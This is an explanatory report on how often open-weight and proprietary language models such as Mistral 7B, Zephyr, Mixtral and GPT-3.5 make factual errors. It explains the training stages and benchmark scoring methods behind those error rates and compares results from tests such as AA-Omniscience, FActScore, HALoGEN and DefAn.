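# Factual error rates in open-weight and proprietary language models: the effects of model family, size and training

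## Which models are compared, and what counts as a factual error

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. Its false statements read as fluently as its true ones, whether the error is a wrong birth year or a court case that never took place. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, and their tests find very different rates for different models. Someone choosing a model will want to know whether models that anyone can download produce false statements more often than those behind a paid service, and whether bigger models do so less often.

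Both questions assume that one can change a single feature of a model and keep the others fixed. In practice, an open-weight model is often also smaller than the proprietary model it is compared with, trained on different text and tuned differently. We need some terms to separate these differences.

### From base model to chatbot

A language model takes in the text so far as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has about seven billion. Any facts the model can recall, such as the names of the kings of Portugal, are stored in the same parameters that produce its grammar, not in a separate table.

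Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at every position the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does little else reliably. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

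In instruction tuning, developers train a base model further on example requests and good replies so that it responds to requests. They often follow this with preference training, which uses judgments by people or another model about which of two replies is better. With reinforcement learning, developers typically train a second model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a second model. Both methods make the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that were preferred, which can include confident, detailed replies that are false.

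Size becomes ambiguous in a mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") model keeps most of its parameters in feed-forward blocks, and every token passes through all of them. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, a mixture of experts has several parallel blocks, the experts, in place of each one, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token:

$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

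Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the router assigns to that expert, which is zero for all but the few experts selected. Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs and limit how much it can store. Its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, largely determine how much computation it takes to run.

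### What "open" covers

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, which is what most people mean by an open model. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates that the best of these models now trail the leading proprietary ones in general ability by a little over four months. The download usually leaves out the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none had the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for.

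An open-pipeline model comes with its training data and code as well. The usual example is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released all of this for a national model. Developers do not release proprietary models, so users send text to a service and get text back.

Disclosure varies a good deal within these groups. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred points of disclosure about their flagship models. Among companies with proprietary flagships, Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose flagships are open-weight, scored well there, as expected, since anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model. Writer scored equally well,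 although it sells access to a proprietary model.

Open-weight and proprietary developers look much more alike in what they disclose about training data. Four of the five open-weight developers gave the size of their training set, and so did Writer, but most of them gave little more. Eight of the thirteen companies, including one open-weight developer, disclosed neither the size of the data nor its mix of languages and subjects. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train the model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a reader cannot tell whether a good score reflects broad knowledge or training on the test questions.

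Most open-weight models are released without their training data, which makes their factual errors harder to explain. If a model gets a date wrong, the obvious next step is to look for that date in its training text, but outsiders can do this no better for most open-weight models than for proprietary ones. Downloaded weights do let researchers repeat a test on the same model years later, or tune the model and measure what changed. Proprietary services do not guarantee that. Once OpenAI shuts a model down, it no longer accepts requests through the company's standard interface, so outsiders cannot rerun old experiments on it.

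A developer also does not always stay in one group. Mistral AI, a French company that became known for its downloadable models, had a proprietary flagship model, Mistral Medium 3, by 2025. Wan and colleagues gave it no points on any of the 34 items about data, computing and training.

### Mistral 7B and its relatives

Many of the early comparisons use the same small model, Mistral 7B. Mistral AI announced it on 27 September 2023 in *Mistral 7B* (2023), with 7.3 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. In a paper also titled *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) published its architecture, including the layer dimensions, but did not describe the pretraining text. They suspected that the model's small number of parameters limits how much knowledge it can hold.

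Mistral 7B is useful for studying errors because other groups were free to tune the same base model in their own ways. If two models share one pretraining run, a difference between their scores cannot come from what they saw in pretraining. The shared base seems to matter a lot. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, tested 20 models on 15 tasks and found that the results grouped by model family more than by kind of tuning. A model family is a set of models from one developer with a common architecture and common pretraining data. Hong and colleagues think the shared architecture and data explain the grouping, but they inferred this from the results and did not vary either one by experiment.

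Mistral-Instruct is Mistral AI's own tuned version of its base model. Jiang and colleagues trained the base on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented the result as a preliminary demonstration that the base is easy to tune. The name covers several versions, so a score reported only for "Mistral-Instruct" could belong to any of them. Hong and colleagues tested version 0.1. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) used version 0.2, which accepts up to 32,000 tokens and drops sliding-window attention, a method that limits how far back each layer can attend (4,096 tokens in the original model). Version 0.3 followed in May 2024, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2024) page.

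A team at Hugging Face built Zephyr by training the Mistral 7B base model in two stages, mostly on data from other language models (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023).

For the supervised stage, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model first trained on the whole set capitalized words incorrectly and often began even simple answers with "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitalization and filtered the set down to about 200,000 dialogues. The filters may also have removed some honest admissions of ignorance, which could affect how readily the model guesses, but the paper has no breakdown of the removed dialogues.

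The preference stage used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four replies each from different models. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, had rated every reply on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues took the reply with the highest average as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. DPO then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes the average, over all these pairs, of

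$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_0$ the model after the supervised stage. Each fraction measures how much more probable a reply has become since that stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the whole expression rises when the preferred reply's fraction increases relative to the rejected one's. The constant $\beta$, which the team set at 0.1, controls how far the model drifts from $\pi_0$.

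That formula has no term for truth, which enters only through GPT-4's ratings. Honesty is one of several criteria in those ratings, so an accurate but unhelpful reply can be ranked below its alternative. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4, as an evaluator, tends to favor verbose and potentially incorrect replies. Their warning concerned test scores, but GPT-4's ratings were also used to train their model.

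Without the supervised stage, the model failed to learn from the preference pairs and had trouble even with the chat format. Training the final Zephyr involved one pass over the dialogues and three over the pairs, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. This is a tiny amount of compute next to pretraining, and it accounts for the entire difference between Zephyr and its base model.

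OpenHermes 2.5 is a third tuning of the same base, by a developer known as Teknium. According to Teknium, in *OpenHermes 2.5*, the tuning set had a million entries, mostly GPT-4 output, with code making up an estimated 7 to 14 percent. The model card mentions no preference stage. Teknium later released the full set (Willison 2024, *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*). As with Zephyr, anyone can read the tuning data, but the far larger body of text used to train the base remains unknown.

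Mixtral 8x7B uses Mistral 7B's architecture but is not a fine-tuned version of it. It replaces each feed-forward block with eight experts, two of which process any one token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). It has 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, rather than the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward blocks are repeated. According to the published dimensions, these blocks hold about 5.6 billion of Mistral 7B's 7.3 billion parameters. Eight sets plus the remaining 1.7 billion make roughly 47 billion, and two sets plus the same remainder make 13 billion.

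The word "expert" is slightly misleading for these blocks. The Mixtral team found that the router chose very similar distributions of experts for biology abstracts and philosophy papers, so no block specializes in biology. Comparing Mixtral with Mistral 7B doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Mixtral's pretraining data had a markedly larger share of languages other than English, and its instruction-tuned version went through DPO after supervised tuning.

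GPT-3.5, the usual proprietary model in these early comparisons, is harder to describe precisely. A Microsoft moderator's reply in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (Machida, 2023) described it as a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, and ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and lists several snapshots, which are fixed versions of the model, but gives no parameter count. Tunstall and colleagues put a dash for its size in their results table. When a 7B model does worse than GPT-3.5, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the gap is due to size. Zephyr was also trained on dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, so the two models are not independent.

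### Errors about the world and departures from a text

Researchers use "hallucination" for two kinds of failure that need different tests. A model fails on factuality when its output disagrees with the world, as in Hong and colleagues' example of a model that names Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon. It fails on faithfulness when its output disagrees with a text the user has supplied. A summary that contradicts the article it summarizes is unfaithful even if the article is wrong and the summary is right.

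One task on the leaderboard puts faithfulness to a source in conflict with factual accuracy. It pairs a question with a passage in which a random name of the same kind has replaced the correct answer. A model passes only if it repeats the false name, so one that ignores the passage and gives the true answer from memory fails. Tuning can also improve faithfulness while reducing factual accuracy, as it did for Mistral-Instruct relative to its base model in the leaderboard's results. A low error rate at summarizing documents is therefore weak evidence that a model will get facts right without a source.

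Errors about the world also vary in kind. A model that links Lindbergh to the moon landing wrongly joins a real person to a real event. A model can also cite a journal article that nobody wrote. Fabrication is the general word for a specific false statement presented as fact, and an invented reference is its clearest example. Most scoring schemes count both errors as wrong, but they may well have different origins. A wrong date can come straight from a wrong web page, whereas an invented article probably has no original anywhere in the training data. Some answers are only out of date. A model with a cutoff in September 2021 may name an office-holder who has since left, and a grader with a current answer sheet will mark that wrong as well.

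Errors about the world show up most directly on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters, without documents or search. Many commercial services now look things up before replying, so closed-book scores are a poor guide to their everyday use. But these scores isolate what a model's parameters store and how the model responds when they don't contain the answer. The rest of this report mainly covers closed-book errors.

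## How an error rate is calculated

To measure how often a model is wrong on closed-book questions, a tester writes the questions, tells the model whether it may decline to answer, has a grader sort the replies, and combines the grades in a formula. Testers make different choices at each step, and these choices can change which model ranks higher.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a convenient example because the company published its prompts for both the model and the grader. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give a sample question in *AA-Omniscience*: how much heat does a short ton of coke made from bituminous coal release when burned? The model must reply in millions of Btu, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8.

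### Writing and choosing the questions

The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The words "to one decimal place" in the coke question also prevent ambiguity, since 25 would otherwise be a fair answer.

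Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. An accuracy of 39% on this test therefore doesn't show how often a model answers everyday questions correctly. The same is true of SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe choosing questions that would be difficult for GPT-4. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they included only questions that at least one GPT-4 model had answered wrongly.

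This kind of filtering can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. Suppose two models can each answer half of a set, independently. If the tester removes every question the first model gets right, that model's score drops to zero, while the second still answers half of what remains. Real filters are milder, but models closely related to the filtering model probably also fall relative to others, because they are likely to share many of its gaps in knowledge.

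*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, gives some evidence of this filtering effect. The team cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and, when several came from the same source, preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the shortened set than on the full one, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The newer Gemini models' scores hardly changed, and the team also corrected wrong reference answers and rebalanced the topics, which may have affected the scores too.

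The wording of the questions could also favor certain models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models in the GPT-5 family.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved AA-Omniscience to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public. It also repaired faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page attributes this to the new question set, not to any decline in the models. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

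### Permission to abstain

The model receives the coke question without documents or search tools. It is instructed to reply with just the answer, or to say that it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Each model is run once on the whole set. Ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical net scores, so chance has little effect at this stage.

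The research group Epoch AI gives models the opposite instruction. The prompt described on its *SimpleQA Verified* page begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and says that a wrong answer carries no penalty. A model that has not stored the heating value of coke might decline under AA-Omniscience's instruction but guess 28.0 under Epoch AI's, adding a wrong answer to its total although its knowledge is the same. Epoch AI's results should therefore be closer to a pure measure of knowledge, while AA-Omniscience's also depend on whether a model can identify the questions it can't answer.

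Models differ widely in how often they abstain, even under the same conditions. In Haas and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 34% of the questions and GPT-4.1 attempted 99%.

### Grading the reply

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that word-for-word matching against the reference answer misses many correct replies. Testers now often use a second language model as the grader. Jackson and colleagues picked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading better than the other three models they tried, including GPT-5. The grader is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns one of four grades. For the coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

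How less tidy replies are graded depends on the wording of the grading prompt, which is not always consistent. In AA-Omniscience's prompt, a reply of 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference is 28. Haas and colleagues replaced the original SimpleQA rule about significant figures with an acceptable range for each numerical question. As a result, a reply of 8,333 United Nations volunteers, against a reference of 8,282, was graded correct instead of incorrect. The rule change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

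Graders can also mistake wrong answers for abstentions. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, the grader too often marked irrelevant or garbled replies as not attempted. On replies from one model, it agreed with human experts about this distinction only 75% of the time, and a rewritten prompt raised agreement to 98%. This kind of mistake doesn't change a model's accuracy, but it makes the model look more cautious than it is.

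Overall agreement between model graders and people is usually high. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labeled 400 short answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.97 and 0.93 for the grader with each person, and 0.95 for the two people with each other. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model grader correctly judged 92% of the facts in short answers and 94% of those in long ones. The choice of grader can also matter little. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 replies.

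A grader can agree with people on most answers and still be biased in one direction. On the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with people in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% it rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. As a result, the grader put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, while people put it at 72%. The ranking of models would not change if they all lost ten points, but this grader was too strict with answers that were true but underspecified, so models that reply briefly may lose more than others.

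Graders also often come from the same family as a model under test. In AA-Omniscience, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers as well as those of other models. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that model graders are known to favor their own output. The study with 400 labeled answers looked for this bias but found little sign of it. Half of those answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and half from GPT-4o, and the grader's agreement with people was similar for both. Comparing a short reply with a reference answer probably leaves less room for favoritism than judging which of two essays is better.

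AA-Omniscience has since changed graders twice, first to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and then, in August 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When announcing the second change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index. But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the index that summer, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a model's score on the test itself could have shifted by several points without moving the index by one.

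### From grades to a rate

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and $N$ their total. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{guess rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}$$

Artificial Analysis calls the guess rate the "hallucination rate". A rate of 81% means that, of the questions a model did not get right, it answered 81% wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The figure is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false. The net score (originally the Omniscience Index) runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones scores zero.

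The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is $i/N$. Since $p+i+a$ equals $N-c$, this wrong-answer share splits into two factors:

$$\frac{i}{N} = \frac{N-c}{N} \cdot \frac{i}{N-c} = (1-\text{accuracy}) \times \text{guess rate}$$

A model can give fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them, and a low share of wrong answers does not show which happened.

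The scores in the table below date from November 2025 and appear only to show the arithmetic. Jackson and colleagues gave accuracy and guess rate for the first three models, and accuracy and net score for Claude 4.1 Opus. The other figures follow from the formulas. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong answers combined, leaving out partly correct ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score | Wrong among attempted |
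|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 | 46% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%. It therefore answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, the lowest share of the four models. These wrong answers made up about 58% of its attempts, the highest share of the four. Its rank among these models changes from most to least reliable when errors are counted per answer instead of per question.

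Even the partly correct answers can affect the comparison. The lowest attempt rate in the test was 42% and the next lowest was 65%, so the 42% is almost certainly Haiku's. If so, about 4% of its replies were partly correct. Counting them as attempts lowers its last figure to about 52%, and GPT-5 (high) might then do slightly worse than Haiku.

The net score also depends on how much is deducted for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues deduct one point and suggest half a point as a possible revision. With half a point, GPT-5 (high) would overtake Haiku, which would fall from third of the four to last. With more than about 2.1 points, Haiku would come first, but all four would score well below zero, and a model that declined every question would score higher than any of them. Such a model would already have placed fourth of the 36 under the published formula. The right deduction depends on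 how much harm a false answer does to the person who receives it, so no test result can determine it.

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use another formula, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With $t$ for the number of attempts, it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{N+t}$$

F1 penalizes a wrong answer only mildly, by adding one to the denominator. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost equal F1 scores on SimpleQA Verified, 28.3 and 28.2. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions, answering 19.2% of the full set correctly and about 16% wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9%, answering 27.8% of the full set correctly and about 69% wrongly. By AA-Omniscience's formula, their net scores would be about 3 and −41.

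These formulas also differ in when a guess raises the expected score. A guess raises expected accuracy if it has any chance of being right, but it raises the expected net score only if that chance is above one half. For F1, the threshold is half of the model's current F1 score, or about 14% for these two models. A model tuned for F1 would therefore guess far more often than one tuned for the net score.

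### Scoring long texts

A biography or a report contains dozens of claims, so a single grade for the whole text is too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced a measure that divides the text first. They had each model write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, then split every biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a text $y$, the text's score is the share of them that Wikipedia supports:

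$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines. When people checked the responses, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. But ChatGPT had declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would be 50.0% and its lead would shrink from about 16 points to about 8.

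FActScore measures precision (how much of what a model wrote is true) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there). A model can therefore raise its score by writing less, especially by stopping early, since Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of a biography. They estimated similar scores for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, although GPT-4 wrote about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT about 37. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reprints the estimates as 73.1% for GPT-4 and 71.6% for ChatGPT. At those rates, GPT-4 would have made about 16 unsupported statements per biography and ChatGPT about 10. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score.

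Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built automatic graders. The choice of grader mattered much more here than for short answers. When ChatGPT judged each fact from memory, it rated its own biographies 90% accurate and InstructGPT's 82%, far above the human figures. Its rating was only three points too high for Perplexity AI, a service that searches the web before answering. People had ranked Perplexity AI first and InstructGPT last, but this grader ranked ChatGPT first and Perplexity AI last. A grader working from memory cannot catch mistakes that it shares with the model under test, which may be why ChatGPT overrated its own family so much. When it also received relevant Wikipedia passages, its ratings were within seven points of the human figures and its ranking matched the human one.

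Graders can give different scores even when they all have retrieved passages. Lage and Ostermann gave the same biographies and retrieved passages to four open-weight graders, whose scores for ChatGPT ranged from 49.7% with Qwen to 78.4% with OLMo. All four put ChatGPT, InstructGPT and Perplexity AI in the same order as people did. The order is less reliable when models are closer in accuracy. One of Min and colleagues' two preferred automatic graders placed GPT-4 slightly ahead of ChatGPT, and the other placed it slightly behind. FActScores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same grader.

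HALoGEN extends this approach to nine tasks and 10,923 prompts. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, split each reply into units suited to the task, such as the names of code packages or the titles of cited papers, and check them against a source such as Python's package index or a database of research papers. They report three measures. The response ratio is the share of prompts that a model answers. The hallucination score is the average share of unsupported units in those answers, much like one minus the FActScore. The utility score is the average over all prompts of

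$$g(x) = \begin{cases} R\,(1-f) & \text{if the model should answer} \\ 1-R & \text{if the model should decline} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it declines, and $f$ is here the unsupported share of the answer. The prompts that a model should decline include requests to describe a meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, and requests for references that support a false claim.

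A model can score well on utility but badly on hallucination, or the reverse. When asked for references, Alpaca 7B, a small model, invented 72% of the titles it gave but had the best utility score because it answered only 3% of the prompts. A model that replied with real papers would get a utility score of zero, because models are not supposed to answer these prompts.

Ravichander and colleagues tested the language-model checks in three of HALoGEN's tasks against their own labels, using 100 units per task. Agreement was 91% for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for the impossible meetings. Like FActScore, HALoGEN's measures do not measure coverage, so a biography of one true sentence gets a perfect score.

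## Mistral, Zephyr and GPT-3.5: what the early comparisons found

Three comparisons from 2024 and early 2025 tested Mistral 7B or closely related models. In DefAn, a short-answer test, Zephyr had the highest average error rate of six models. In HALoGEN, two proprietary OpenAI models did better on average than twelve open-weight ones. The Hallucinations Leaderboard covered only open-weight models, but it tested Mistral 7B alongside three tuned versions. The details of each test make it hard to defend general conclusions about open weights or a training method from these results.

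### Six models on short questions

*DefAn* (Rahman, Usman and colleagues, 2024) contains about 75,000 prompts, each answered by a single name, place, date or number. The prompts cover eight domains: World Cup finals, the Australian census, Nobel Prizes, Oscars, the dates countries joined two international organizations, the QS university rankings, the host cities of computer science conferences, and mathematics. The team published 68,093 prompts and kept 7,485 hidden so that developers could not train on them.

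The prompts far outnumber the separate questions because the team put every question outside mathematics in fifteen wordings. ChatGPT drafted the wordings and people checked them. The public set contains 15,218 mathematics problems and 3,525 other questions.

Two of the six models, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, were proprietary. The open-weight models were Zephyr, Mixtral 8x7B and two from Meta's Llama family. A program extracted the claim from each reply and compared it with the reference answer. The factual error rate is the share of replies that failed this comparison. Abstentions count as errors, so the rate cannot show how often a model guessed.

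The table gives error rates on the public set for the five domains in which the models differ. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from the published domain figures.

| Model | World Cup | Nobel Prizes | Oscars | Joining dates | Conference cities | Average of these five | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 35% | 10% | 57% | 31% | 30% | 55% |
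| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 21% | 35% | 42% | 54% | 47% | 40% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 59% | 56% | 69% | 52% | 51% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 63% | 29% | 71% | 65% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 90% | 33% | 85% | 85% | 62% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 50% | 91% | 68% | 95% | 82% | 77% | 85% |

Rahman and colleagues report an overall range of 59% to 82%, but averaging their domain figures gives 55% to 85% over domains and 72% to 91% over prompts. They describe Zephyr as the worst model in most domains, but on the public set it was alone in last place in four of the eight domains, never by more than 12 points.

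In the three domains missing from the table, the six models' error rates were 100% on the census, 88% to 97% on university rankings and 98% to 100% on mathematics. These domains make up about two thirds of the public prompts, so any average over prompts mostly reflects questions that all six models usually got wrong.

The census questions ask for figures such as the number of children under five in New South Wales in 2001. Each model answered each question fifteen times, and the team measured the share of replies that gave the model's most common answer. On the census questions this share was one in fifteen for every model, the lowest possible value, so the models apparently produced a new number each time. A model that had memorized a wrong figure in training would probably have repeated it.

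Many of the ranking questions were also impossible for GPT-3.5, because they cover the 2022 to 2024 rankings and its knowledge ends in September 2021. The journal version of *DefAn* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) checked this effect on the newer GPT-4o, which got about 20% of the 2022 and 2023 rankings wrong and 65% of the 2024 ones.

The mathematics result is hard to believe. The problems range from sums like 1 + 1 to differential calculus, and GPT-3.5 should answer more than 2% of them correctly. Errors in the answer key or in extracting the model's answers seem at least as likely an explanation as a near-total inability to do mathematics.

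Even in the other five domains, open-weight models sometimes made fewer errors than proprietary ones. Llama 2 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the World Cup, and both Llama models beat Gemini on the Oscars. The journal version added three models, whose average error rates over the same five domains are 12% for GPT-4o, 44% for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 47% for Qwen2.5-14B. With these included, the averages range from 12% to 40% for proprietary models and from 44% to 77% for open-weight ones. They vary by about 30 points within each group, while the worst proprietary model and the best open-weight one are only 4 points apart.

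The models differ in size as well as openness. The 2024 paper lists Mixtral as a 7B model, although it has 47 billion parameters, and credits Zephyr to Mistral AI instead of Hugging Face. With Mixtral's size corrected, the original comparison is of three models of seven or eight billion parameters and one of 47 billion against two services of undisclosed size. In the journal version, the team acknowledges that the design cannot support firm causal conclusions about size or openness.

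### Did long replies inflate the error rate?

DefAn separately measures whether a reply follows the requested format. Many prompts ask only for a number or a name, and a model fails if it writes a passage instead or goes off topic. Zephyr failed on at least 96% of the prompts in six of the eight public domains, and Mixtral on at least 94% in seven. Gemini's failure rate was below 30% in every domain except joining dates, where it reached 57%.

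Format failures could have raised the factual error rate, because a program had to extract the answer from each reply. According to the journal version, the team used simple string matching for well-formatted replies. For long or unstructured ones, they used software that picks out names, dates and numbers, and accepted approximate matches. Nearly all of Zephyr's and Mixtral's replies must have gone through this second procedure, which can fail in more ways. For example, a paragraph about a university's rank may also contain a year and the number of universities ranked, and the program could pick the wrong figure.

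In a worked example that appears in both versions, the team asked Gemini in fifteen wordings for Kobe University's 2022 rank, which was 386. They counted three replies as correct, including a full sentence containing the right rank, so an answer can break the format and still be scored as correct. But the twelve factual errors in the journal version include the reply "Kobe University is located in Japan", which is true. The 2024 paper prints a different reply to the same prompt, so the example may be partly an illustration. Even so, it shows that the scoring treats an irrelevant reply as a factual error.

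Mixtral's results suggest that this effect was limited, at least for names and places. Mixtral broke the format on 95% of the World Cup prompts but got only 20% of them wrong, so the program must have found the right answer in most of Mixtral's long replies. Since Zephyr and Mixtral broke the format about equally often, format failures alone are unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between their five-domain averages. They could still explain part of it if Zephyr's replies were longer or more confused.

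The hidden questions about the Oscars give mixed evidence of a leak. Zephyr's factual error rate was 68% on the public questions and 20% on the hidden ones, close to GPT-3.5's 19%. Its format failures also fell, from 76% to 41%, which fits the idea of a leak. But Mixtral's factual error rate fell just as steeply, from 56% to 11%, while its format failures only fell from 87% to 71%. The hidden set has only 67 separate questions on the Oscars, and they were probably easier for Zephyr and Mixtral. The gap between Zephyr and GPT-3.5 shrank from 58 points to one with this different sample of questions from the same domain.

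### Rankings that change with the task

Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models on HALoGEN's nine tasks and collected about 150,000 replies. In the table below, the figures for the first six tasks are hallucination scores, meaning the average share of units that are unsupported. In the last three tasks, a model should decline the prompts, and the figures are the share it accepted. The Mistral model is Mistral-Instruct version 0.2.

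| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17% | 52% | 33% | 51% |
| Software packages | 6% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Summaries | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Simplified texts | 6% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Yes-or-no questions with reasons | 83% | 79% | 77% | 57% |
| Counting questions | 66% | 75% | 65% | 83% |
| Accepted: impossible meetings | 4% | 68% | 35% | 0% |
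| Accepted: references for false claims | 67% | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Accepted: impossible lists | 38% | 33% | 81% | 50% |

The biography results fit the usual expectation that the proprietary model has more factual knowledge. GPT-3.5 made about 26 claims per person, of which 3.5 were wrong. Mistral 7B made 19, almost 10 of them wrong. Mixtral made 27, with 8.6 wrong, so it made about twice as many correct claims as Mistral 7B and slightly fewer false ones.

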